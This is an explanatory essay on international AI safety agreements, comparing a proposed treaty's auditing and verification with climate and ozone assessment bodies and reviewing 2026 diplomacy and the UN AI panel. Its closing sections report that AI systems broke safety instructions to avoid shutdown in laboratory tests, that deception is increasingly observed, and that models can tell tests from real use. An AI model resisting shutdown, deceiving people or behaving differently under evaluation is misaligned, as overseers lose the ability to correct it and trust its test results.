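# Scientific assessment, technical standards and incentives in support of international AI safety agreements

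## What do scientific assessment, standards and incentives contribute to an AI agreement?

An international AI safety agreement is an arrangement between governments to limit the dangers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Researchers and campaigners have drafted many such agreements since 2023. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the drafts and adds another, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The treaty remains a proposal, but it is short and concrete enough to be a useful example of what an agreement would have to contain.

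The drafts respond to two kinds of danger. People may misuse a model to produce fake content, attack computer systems, or build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model may also malfunction, with results ranging from unreliable or biased answers to a loss of human control over the system. Experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is and how soon it might happen. Some think it could end in "the marginalization or extinction of humanity", in the words of the *International AI Safety Report*, a research review commissioned by the British government. The drafts offer little on job losses, environmental damage or global inequality.

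National laws could deal with some of this, but Scholefield and colleagues explain why they would struggle. The supply chain for AI chips runs through many countries, so no single state can easily check who is training what. The harms also cross borders, and states compete with each other. A government that slows its own developers bears the whole burden, while its rivals free ride, sharing in the extra safety without slowing down themselves and perhaps taking the lead.

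A treaty can forbid "unacceptable risk" without settling which risks are real, how to detect them in a particular model, or why a government would accept the rule. Scientific assessment, a structured review of existing research that experts write to inform governments, addresses which risks are real. Technical standards, which are documented and agreed specifications of a term, measurement, process or level of performance, address how to detect them. Incentives address why a government would accept the rule.

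### Treaties, framework conventions and voluntary commitments

A binding agreement creates legal obligations for the states that accept it. Several of the drafts are binding and would set up an international agency to administer the rules. The obvious precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose statute a UN conference approved in 1956 and whose mandate grew under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Most drafters want as many states as possible to join, though the campaign group PauseAI gives priority to the United States and China. A treaty between two states may be easier to reach.

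A framework convention is a treaty that sets general duties first and leaves the details to later protocols. The UN climate convention, for example, states the objective of stabilising greenhouse gas concentrations and creates a Conference of the Parties that can adopt protocols. The legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas favour this form for AI. They worry that separate treaties would fragment the law, and they like that a framework can set firm duties where political will and technical knowledge exist and looser ones where they do not. But they recognise that a convention broad enough for everyone to sign may require very little of anyone, so they would list the protocols at the start, with dates for negotiating them, and write the verification mechanisms into the original text.

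Voluntary commitments, or "soft law", include declarations, codes of conduct and most technical standards. Some researchers think these are all that governments can manage for now, because the great powers are rivals, the US, China and the EU take different approaches, and treaties are slow to make. They think a patchwork of declarations and norms might make firmer commitments possible later.

Whether an agreement is voluntary or binding matters less at this stage than it may seem, because a treaty duty to test models for dangerous capabilities would achieve about as little as a voluntary pledge if nobody has agreed what the test is.

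### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose has five provisions.

1. States set a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training, above which the rules apply to a model. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, choose the number, decide how to calculate it and revise it.
2. Developers above the threshold submit their models to audit. The audits consist of evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Safety institutes or other public bodies carry out some of the evaluations during development, with partial or full access to the model's inner workings. If an institute finds an unacceptable risk, the state must make sure that development pauses.
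3. The same developers undergo audits of their security and governance. Accredited private firms could do this work, and they would look at risk management and at whether staff take safety seriously.
4. Cloud companies that rent out computing power check who their customers are and report how much computation each one uses.
5. States verify one another's compliance by watching the supply of chips and data centres, with inspections where necessary.

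The treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would cover civilian and military models, in companies and in government. It has no exemption like the one in several rival drafts, which would let a single international laboratory build models forbidden to everyone else. Scholefield and colleagues insist that the US and China be parties to the treaty, because it would not be effective without them.

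The threshold has more precedent than any other provision. Drafters measure training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. More training computation tends to produce a more capable model, and more capable models can be more dangerous. Computation also depends on physical chips from a concentrated industry, which one group of researchers says makes it "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". But the link between computation and capability is only an observed pattern, and better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given capability, so any threshold will have to be revised. Drafters also disagree on the starting point, with proposals ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousand-fold difference. The EU's AI Act sets its line for "systemic risk" at 10²⁵. The treaty allows for this uncertainty by using the threshold to decide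 which models to audit, and it requires a halt only if the audit goes badly.

Alongside the treaty text, the paper describes five processes on which any such agreement would rest: building scientific consensus, standardisation, auditing, verification and incentivisation. Most of the treaty deals with auditing and verification. No clause creates a body to assess the science, names a standard for the audits, or offers states anything in return for joining. The paper addresses these gaps only in its recommendations. It favours annual technical reports from the safety institutes, suggests that standards will probably have to come from outside the established standards organisations to be ready in time, and presents trade and benefit sharing (giving other states access to AI resources, technology or income) as the most promising incentives. In place of the missing clauses, the treaty has to rely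 on the words "unacceptable risk".

### One rule followed through

Suppose the treaty required states to pause development of any model above the threshold at which it would enable someone without scientific training to make a biological weapon. Few governments would object to the aim, but making the rule work would require all five processes.

Assessment comes first because someone has to establish that the danger is real enough to justify stopping a very expensive project. AI governance researchers Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis call shared scientific understanding a "precondition for progress" on climate change and biodiversity. Without it, each government relies on its own agencies or companies, and a government that doubts the danger will see an agreement's rules as a rival's attempt to slow it down. An assessment by one country's scientists would hardly help, so Pouget and Dennis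 want several reports with different contributors, including one from a UN scientific panel that would cover benefits as well as risks.

An assessment can name biological weapons as a danger and still leave open how to recognise a dangerous model. A standard has to specify this, which is hard. Many evaluations ask a model questions about biology. The researcher Luca Righetti has pointed out that the results are better evidence of safety than of danger. A model that cannot answer the questions is probably safe in this respect, but a model that can answer them may still be of no use to a novice in a laboratory. Righetti would prefer tests that would settle the matter for a sceptical policymaker, such as a hypothetical randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon. Scores on the question-based tests can also change considerably when the prompts are reworded.

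A usable standard would have to specify the task, the prompts, the help that testers may give the model, and the score at which the duty to pause begins. Otherwise, two institutes can test the same model in good faith and reach opposite conclusions, and the developer will cite the conclusion that favors it.

The tests also cannot yet provide the assurance the treaty requires. Scholefield and colleagues want institutes to be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk, but the UK's institute has said that evaluations cannot at present certify a system as safe. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who drafted another of the treaties, would require developers to supply positive evidence of safety, as other high-risk industries do, but they concede that developers cannot yet explain how their systems reach conclusions. Inconclusive results will therefore be common, and a standard with no rule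 for them leaves the decision to whoever runs the test.

Auditing checks whether an actual model meets the standard. Developers know their own products best, and some argue that this makes them the better testers. But they also have an obvious interest in passing, and if they are the only testers, each company judges its own compliance. Merlin Stein and colleagues propose that private auditors run routine benchmarks, which require only an ordinary user's access, and that public bodies with security clearance handle the critical risks. The biological rule clearly belongs with the public bodies.

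An institute may get deep access only to models from its own country, so the other parties have to accept results that they cannot reproduce. The British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, which shows that two close allies can share this work but is weak evidence about whether the United States and China could. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official national institute, though researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together performed similar functions.

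Audits cover only declared models, so verification, the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement, has to find the rest. Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial intelligence as the most feasible method, followed by remote sensing of data centres, inspections, and lastly monitoring devices in the chips themselves. The more feasible methods show where chips are and how much power they draw, but not what they are computing or whether the resulting model could guide a novice through a laboratory protocol. For the biological rule, verification can reveal a large training run that no auditor has seen, and auditors then have to assess whether the model is dangerous. Without verification, a state could pause its public models while carrying on in an undeclared facility, and its rivals would know this and have reason to do the same.

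The need for verification also influences which technical measures an agreement uses. Drafters favor compute thresholds partly because outsiders can check them, and a measure that tracked danger more closely might be impossible to verify.

A state that accepts the pause gives up revenue and perhaps a technical lead, while the safety benefits go to everyone. States without frontier developers have a different reason to stay out, since they could attract companies that want to escape the rules. Proposals for changing these incentives include a joint research laboratory, benefit sharing and trade measures. Steven Hoffman and colleagues found in 2022 that treaties have worked better when they concerned trade or finance and contained enforcement mechanisms. Robert Trager and colleagues build on this in their plan for an International AI Organisation, which would certify states that meet international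 standards. To keep its certificate, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states.

If the US and China adopted such a scheme, most other countries would have a strong reason to follow. It is much less clear why those two would adopt it, and the treaty cannot work without them.

Scholefield and colleagues admit that the sequence may not begin with an assessment, because the public and governments may respond only to concrete harm. They therefore want companies to report incidents now, before any treaty exists, to build evidence and support.

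### Diplomacy by December 2026

The Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention, which covers AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, is the first legally binding international treaty on AI, according to Scholefield and colleagues. It binds only the states that ratify it. Scholefield and colleagues also report that many researchers consider existing efforts, including the convention, insufficient for the risks of advanced AI, because so many of them are voluntary commitments or broad principles.

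A statement of 22 September 2026 came much closer to the Conditional AI Safety Treaty in content. According to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), leaders and ministers from 21 countries joined the European Commission in asking for mandatory testing of frontier models before release and for assessment by outside experts with sufficient access. They want governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents, and every region to have access to trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore, but not the US, China, the UK, France, Japan or India, although the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in the same week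 that he wanted to broker a global agreement during the UK's coming G20 presidency. The statement is a non-binding call to action.

The US and China have taken a separate, narrower path. In September 2026 they discussed AI in their regular trade consultations for the first time, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At talks in Manhattan that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Export controls on chips, the most contentious part of the relationship, were left out (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round due in November, and to a communication channel for incidents.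 Both governments announced the agreement, China through outlets including Xinhua (*China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026).

Neither government has explained publicly what counts as an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House fact sheet contains no definition. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The same article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. As in the biological example, a standard is missing, and in a crisis its absence could matter within hours.

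Before the November meeting, Bessent expected the dialogue to include an exchange of testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would have been a modest start on common standards, though China's public summary had not listed testing among the topics. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Donald Trump objected that rules might slow innovation, while Xi wanted humans to keep control of AI, Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

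The result that Bessent announced the next day concerned weapons. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the Treasury Secretary describing, in the same sentence, a rule that covers "any military decisions" and one that bars autonomy for "major military actions". The second rule is narrower and would leave out most of what armed forces do with AI from day to day. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

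None of the published US-China commitments is a treaty, and on the American side that is deliberate. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, supported the dialogue in September but added that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted by Stan). Only the Council of Europe convention creates legal obligations. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty depends on the United States and China, and neither has agreed to any binding limit on frontier models.

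## Did shared science make the climate and ozone agreements possible?

The claim that shared science is a "precondition for progress" rests on precedent. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) add radiation risks to the examples of climate change and biodiversity, and accept that shared understanding does not guarantee cooperation. Climate is the example most people have in mind, and the order of events seems to fit the claim. The UN General Assembly established the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in December 1988, and governments adopted the UN climate convention four years later.

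In the ozone case, by contrast, governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before scientists had firm evidence that the chemicals it restricts were depleting the ozone layer, and set up the treaty's assessment panels afterwards. Most observers consider Montreal the more successful of the two agreements, so the precedents support something narrower than the claim that shared science makes such agreements possible.

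### How the IPCC writes a report

The IPCC's authors review what other scientists have published, and the panel does no research of its own. Its members are governments. Cecilia Keating's *Q&A* (2026) for the climate news site Carbon Brief describes the usual output as three "working group" reports, on physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on mitigation (ways to cut emissions), followed by a synthesis. The IPCC's procedures (2013) set out each step.

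Work on a report starts with a scoping meeting. Governments, observer organisations and the panel's elected officers, known as the Bureau, nominate the participants, who draft an outline. The member governments then decide whether to go ahead with the report, and agree on its outline, schedule and budget. Governments therefore choose the questions that the scientists answer, which helps make the report useful but also gives governments an early chance to keep a subject out. *Governmental Approval*, a scholarly chapter on the process, reports that states have sometimes opposed references to "fossil fuel" or to national climate pledges, in some cases because oil producers wanted to divert attention from the main causes of warming.

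Governments and observer organisations next nominate authors, who serve as volunteers. The Bureau of each working group selects the authors and may choose people who were not nominated. It must balance scientific viewpoints, regions and genders, and mix newcomers with experienced authors. Each team should normally include at least two people from developing countries.

IPCC authors write a first draft, mainly from peer-reviewed literature, and must present the arguments for each rival view that has significant scientific support. Outside experts then review the draft, normally for eight weeks. After a revision, governments and experts review the second draft together for at least eight weeks. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who must not have written any of it. Once governments have accepted the report, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so anyone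 can look up what changes a government asked for and whether they were made.

IPCC authors express uncertainty in a fixed vocabulary. They rate their confidence in a finding by the strength of the evidence and how far the literature agrees. Where they can estimate a probability, they use terms with defined ranges, such as "likely" (at least 66%) and "very likely" (at least 90%). *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) urges the largest machine-learning conference to copy parts of the IPCC's method. It points out that IPCC authors never vote. They argue until they agree, and if they cannot, the calibrated terms allow them to report the disagreement without forcing a consensus.

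In the last step, governments review the texts, some more closely than others. They approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line and adopt the longer part of the synthesis report section by section. They accept the chapters, which run to thousands of pages, without debating the wording. Acceptance means that they find the chapters comprehensive, objective and balanced. According to an IPCC factsheet (2024), authors may then make substantive changes to a chapter only to bring it into line with the approved summary, and they have to list those changes in writing.

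### What approval buys, and what it costs

Line-by-line approval makes it hard for a government to dismiss the summary later as the opinion of foreign scientists, because its own delegates had the chance to object to each sentence. Climate negotiators can then take the findings as given and argue about what to do. Pouget and colleagues think this is why IPCC findings feed so directly into national and international policy. Keating gives the example of the fifth assessment (2013–14), which many credit with informing the Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C.

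The most obvious drawback is how long the whole process takes, which Pouget and colleagues put at five to seven years. The meetings also overrun. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), which reports from inside the sessions, one in 2025 finished 30 hours late, and such overruns have shut some delegations out of the final decisions. This is a serious flaw in a procedure meant to get everyone to agree. *Politics of Approval*, another scholarly chapter, notes that governments often receive the final draft of a summary only a day, or even an hour, before the session opens, which leaves them little time to prepare.

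Approval also affects the wording. The panel works by consensus, so a determined government can hold up a sentence until the authors find a version it will tolerate. The authors can refuse changes that contradict their chapters, which limits outright falsification, but a delegation can still get an inconvenient point softened or left out. Pouget and colleagues cite the accusation that political compromise has made the panel's projections of climate impacts too optimistic.

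Careful procedures do not catch every mistake. The IPCC's 2007 assessment falsely stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, and both rounds of review missed the error. In 2010, after the error became a scandal, the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, to review the whole process. The IPCC's rules now include a protocol for handling errors.

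### The dispute over the seventh assessment

Governments control the schedule of the IPCC's reports as well as the wording, and since 2024 they have been unable to agree on a schedule. They disagree over whether all three working group reports should be ready in time for the Paris Agreement's next "global stocktake", a five-yearly review of collective progress due to end at the COP33 climate summit in late 2028. At Addis Ababa in October 2026, the members failed for the sixth time to settle the issue, and the chair, Jim Skea, suspended the meeting, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the talks.

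Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, reports that many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want the reports by 2028, while Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya want more time. The second group says a rushed schedule would weaken the science, overload reviewers and leave out research from developing countries. A government source from a developed country told the news agency AFP that some of these arguments were "quite obviously quibbling" (*UN climate experts hold tense Bangkok meet*, The Jakarta Post, 2026).

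Some of the countries objecting to the faster timetable may want to delay the reports, and an oil exporter has an obvious reason to want the one on mitigation to arrive late. But Kenya is not a major oil exporter, and the timetable is tight. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, written for the advocacy group Third World Network, points out that the panel selected its authors only in August 2025 and that the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028. Four timetables were still under discussion when the Addis Ababa meeting was suspended. Two would complete the set of reports in September or October 2028, and the other two would run into 2029. Only the physical science report could be ready by June 2028, so even on the faster schedules the reports on impacts and mitigation would reach the summit after the technical work had finished.

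The members had also failed to agree on a budget, which threatened to halt work at the end of the year. At a virtual session on 4 December 2026, they agreed on a budget for 2027 only and put off the timetable until they meet in Singapore in March (Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026)). Skea had said in April that publication by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called the panel's cheerful press release "misleading" and said work would continue "under very difficult conditions".

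The United States has meanwhile stopped taking part in the IPCC. A presidential memorandum of 7 January 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), ordered federal agencies to leave the IPCC, its biodiversity counterpart and the climate convention. The IPCC has no exit procedure, so in practice a country leaves by no longer participating. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the withdrawal shows that the US had begun to do this before the memorandum. In March 2025 it missed a session for the first time since 1988, and it missed the next one too. It nominated no authors for the seventh assessment and paid nothing in 2025, after providing about 30% of all voluntary contributions in the panel's history.

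American scientists are still involved. Carbon Brief counted 55 authors from US institutions, nominated by other organisations, and charities and universities are helping with travel costs. The reports may therefore lose little American expertise, but they will lack the American government's assent, which the line-by-line procedure exists to obtain. A government can more easily disown a summary if it took no part in approving it.

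### The ozone panels

In 1974 two chemists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. That year governments signed the Vienna Convention, a framework agreement on protecting the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987 and committed industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

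When countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, researchers were still arguing about what had caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and the evidence of ozone loss elsewhere was weak. Stronger findings came in March 1988, when the Ozone Trends Panel, a NASA-led review by more than a hundred scientists, concluded that ozone had also declined over the northern mid-latitudes and that man-made chlorine was primarily responsible for the hole.

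Governments thus accepted a large and expensive cut in CFCs based on a good theory and incomplete observations. But NASA, the World Meteorological Organization and other agencies had published a joint assessment in 1986, with contributions from about 150 scientists, so the negotiators had a common account of how CFCs might do harm and how much remained uncertain.

They also planned for better evidence. Article 6 of the protocol provides for regular assessments, beginning in 1990 and at least every four years after that. According to *Assessment Panels*, an archived account of the system, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) started the process in 1988, and the parties approved four panels at their first meeting, in Helsinki in May 1989. The parties merged the technical and economic panels in 1990, so the UNEP Ozone Secretariat now lists three. The other two cover atmospheric science and environmental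 effects.

From the beginning, the parties tied the panels' work to their own decisions. The original terms of reference, in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VI*, require the science panel to report "in a timely manner as dictated by the needs of the Parties" and to write a ten-page summary that policymakers can understand and use. According to a UNEP document from 1989, a working group would then merge the four reports into one and use it to draft amendments to the protocol. The IPCC has no comparable route from its findings to a treaty text, and its rules require its reports to be neutral on policy. Governments do not negotiate the wording of the ozone panels' reports.

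The parties can also ask the panels narrow questions between the major assessments. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Scientific Assessment Panel (SAP)* lists two reports, from September 2024 and September 2025, that answer requests about emissions of a single gas, HFC-23.

The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel advises on which substitutes exist and whether they work, and each year it evaluates countries' requests for exemptions, as the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* explains. If a government says its manufacturers cannot make asthma inhalers without CFCs, for example, the panel's experts examine whether another propellant would work, whether companies can get it, and how soon patients could switch. Other governments then don't have to rely on the manufacturers' claims, and whether a ban is practical becomes at least partly a technical question that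 experts can answer. The IPCC's mitigation group also assesses options for cutting emissions, but it covers the whole world economy and does not judge whether a particular country still needs a particular coal plant.

The panels were only partly responsible for Montreal's success. Few companies made CFCs, and substitutes turned out to be affordable, whereas almost all economic activity depends on fossil fuels. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. But the panels gave the parties reasons to keep tightening the controls, which a treaty based only on the science of 1987 could not have done.

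An equivalent of the technology panel for frontier AI would have to assess whether a safer way of building or releasing a model would serve the same purpose, and at what cost. Governments would need this advice, as well as advice on the risks, before they could judge a developer's claim that a restriction is unworkable.

### Is shared science a precondition?

If "shared scientific understanding" means firm consensus on cause and effect, the ozone and climate agreements did not depend on it. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol before the Ozone Trends Panel reported. They adopted the climate convention in 1992, two years after the IPCC's first assessment said that unequivocal detection of a human influence on the climate was unlikely for a decade or more. The IPCC did not find "a discernible human influence" until 1995.

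Biodiversity is no better an example of shared science making an agreement possible. Governments signed the Convention on Biological Diversity in 1992 but did not create an equivalent of the IPCC, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), until 2012. IPBES borrows much from the IPCC. Its member states help set the scope of each assessment and approve the summary, though usually in less detail than in the IPCC, according to Pouget and colleagues. It forms temporary expert groups for particular topics and includes indigenous and local knowledge. Each assessment takes about three years. Its 2019 global assessment came out in time to inform the biodiversity targets that governments adopted in 2022, so the science may have helped with this second round of commitments after playing a smaller part in the first.

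A weaker version of the claim holds up better, which is that governments had a common account of the danger, including its uncertainties, before they accepted costly limits on CFCs or emissions. Some agreements may not need even that. The signatories of the Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't need a scientific panel to persuade them that nuclear weapons were dangerous, because they knew what had happened at Hiroshima. Assessment matters more when the worst harm lies in the future and experts dispute its likelihood, as with climate change in 1990 and loss of control over AI now.

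From the late 1990s, William Clark, David Cash, Ronald Mitchell and others compared many global environmental assessments to find out why some had influence and most had little. They concluded that an assessment influences an audience only if that audience sees it as salient (relevant to a decision it faces), credible (scientifically sound) and legitimate (produced by a fair process that took its interests into account). Audiences judge these differently, so the same report can persuade one government but not another. Strengthening one of these qualities can also weaken another. Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that heavy government involvement can damage scientific credibility, while complete isolation from governments can make the findings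 irrelevant to them.

The ozone panels' reports were salient because they arrived when the parties had something to decide. The IPCC has put more of its effort into legitimacy, which has made it slower and, if its critics are right, somewhat less credible. The same theory suggests that the dispute over the seventh assessment is more a conflict between salience and legitimacy than one between supporters and opponents of science. Island states want salient findings, delivered in time for the stocktake. India and Kenya are asking for legitimacy when they seek more research from developing countries and more time for their officials to read it, even if Saudi Arabia finds the argument convenient. A late report will matter less to the stocktake, but governments that felt excluded from a rushed one would find it easier to ignore.

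Scientific assessment cannot settle who should bear the cost of an agreement. The US Senate approved the climate convention by 92 votes to 0 in 1992, according to Carbon Brief's account of the withdrawal. In July 1997, after the science had become firmer, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution opposing any climate treaty that bound the United States without also binding developing countries. The Kyoto Protocol, agreed that December, set binding limits for the United States but not for developing countries, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. American opposition to Kyoto centred on the exemption of China and India, though disagreement about climate science also played a part in the country's politics.

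Disputes over who should bear the burden can also affect which facts governments agree to state. When governments met in Berlin in 2014 to approve the IPCC's summary on mitigation, they removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. The figures were accurate and stayed in the underlying report, but they suggested which countries had become responsible for a growing share of emissions, and so which might have to pay.

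The ozone parties dealt with payment separately, creating a fund in 1990 to cover developing countries' costs. China and India joined the protocol within two years.

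## Who assesses AI risks for the world's governments, and how well?

Two bodies now review AI research for governments, much as the IPCC reviews climate research. One writes the *International AI Safety Report*, which began at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The other, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, first met in March 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel laureate. Neither body recommends policies, and unlike the IPCC, neither asks governments to approve its wording line by line.

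### How the two bodies work

At Bletchley, 30 countries agreed to build a shared understanding of the research on frontier AI. The British government chose Bengio to lead the work and supplied the secretariat. An interim report came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. The field was moving so quickly that the team added two short updates, one on new capabilities in October 2025 and one on technical safeguards in November. The second edition followed in February 2026.

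About a hundred experts contribute to each edition of the International AI Safety Report. Some 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominate people to an advisory panel, which comments on drafts, as do outside academics, campaign groups and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The chair, Yoshua Bengio, and the writers decide what to do with the comments, so a government can object to a sentence but cannot block it. This is far quicker than the IPCC's procedure, but governments have less of a stake in the result. The United States supported the first edition and declined to back the second.

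The UN panel has a more formal basis. In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which created the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a recurring meeting where governments discuss AI policy and hear the panel's findings. The resolution passed by consensus, which a European delegate welcomed, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The United States demanded a recorded vote on a different text at the same meeting, but not on this one.

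By February 2026 the American position had hardened. When the Secretary-General recommended 40 people for the already established panel, the United States insisted on a vote on their appointment. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

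The panel's members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. Governments disagreed over how much say they should have, according to Tony Oweke's article for the Council on Foreign Relations. Developing countries wanted a modest channel for guiding the panel and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any opening for political influence, and they largely prevailed. The panel updates the General Assembly up to twice a year, according to the United Nations, but governments do not review its drafts.

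| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Capabilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, excluding military uses |
| Choice of experts | Britain chose the chair, who leads a team of writers; governments nominate advisers | The Secretary-General recommends 40 members and the General Assembly appoints them |
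| Role of governments | Their nominees comment on drafts | They hear updates and discuss the finished reports |
| Outside review | Academics, campaign groups and companies comment before publication | Informal consultation, at the panel's discretion |
| Frequency | Yearly, with updates | Yearly, with thematic briefs |
| Main publications | January 2025 and February 2026 editions | July 2026 preliminary report and September 2026 brief |

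Resolution 79/325 confines the UN panel to the "non-military domain". The panel interprets this as also excluding the military side of chemical and biological misuse. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, however, would cover both military and civilian models. If governments negotiate limits on military AI, they will need advice from another source.

The panel also had to write its preliminary report quickly, in about three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The haste shows in small errors. The executive summary states that over 60% of the jobs of 2018 are new since 1945, while the economics chapter gives roughly 60% since 1940, and only for the United States. The reference list also includes the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* twice, under different numbers. These errors are less serious than the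 IPCC's error about Himalayan glaciers, but wider consultation with outside experts usually catches such mistakes, and the panel described that as a step still to come. Its next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

### What they concluded about catastrophic risk

The January 2025 safety report found that experts broadly agreed that the AI systems of the time could not escape human control, but disagreed about later ones. According to e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, some experts considered a loss of control implausible, others considered it likely, and a third group thought the likelihood modest but the harm severe enough to deserve attention. This is useful to a government because it shows that no agreed probability exists and that a person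 can favour precautions without thinking a loss of control likely.

The February 2026 edition still concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, but it reported progress in relevant areas, such as working without supervision. Models had also become better at telling a test from real use, so tests could miss a dangerous ability. The edition also reported that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help a novice with biological weapons. When asked later that month what had changed since the first edition, Bengio pointed to the rise of AI agents that work for long periods, hold login credentials and interact with each other, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). Bengio's main worry in his launch statement, quoted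 in Vietnam Investment Review's *International report maps AI safety landscape*, was that safeguards were not keeping pace with capabilities.

In July, the UN panel also warned that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", through misuse by people with little expertise or through a loss of control over autonomous systems. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said in the press release that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. He was describing a lack of evidence for safety, not estimating the danger. A drug regulator would treat that lack of evidence as a reason to withhold approval, whereas most governments let AI developers release a model unless someone shows that it is dangerous.

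The panel was more tentative about biological weapons. It thought AI was lowering the expertise needed to develop and use engineered organisms, but it called the extent of the risk "poorly understood" and listed it among the subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions. A treaty rule that halted development when a model could help a novice build such a weapon would therefore depend on a question that the UN's own scientists consider open.

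The panel has a mandate to document disagreement as well as consensus, and it did this well for economics. It reported forecasts that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years alongside others of a 5–7% gain in GDP. It also contrasted an American study that found falling employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI with Danish data showing almost no effect. It offered no comparable range of opinion on loss of control, although its forty members, specialists in fields from robotics to children's rights, are unlikely to have agreed on such a disputed question. A disclaimer describes the report as a "broad consensus" and adds that members need not endorse every point, but readers cannot tell which points divided them.

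The strength of the evidence can also be hard to judge. In the executive summary, the panel reports that AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down "in laboratory settings". In the main text, it describes deception as "increasingly observed in practice" and cites similar shutdown behaviour as evidence that deception is relevant to loss of control, without mentioning the laboratory setting. With a fixed vocabulary like the IPCC's, the panel would have had to decide how strongly the experiments supported its claims.

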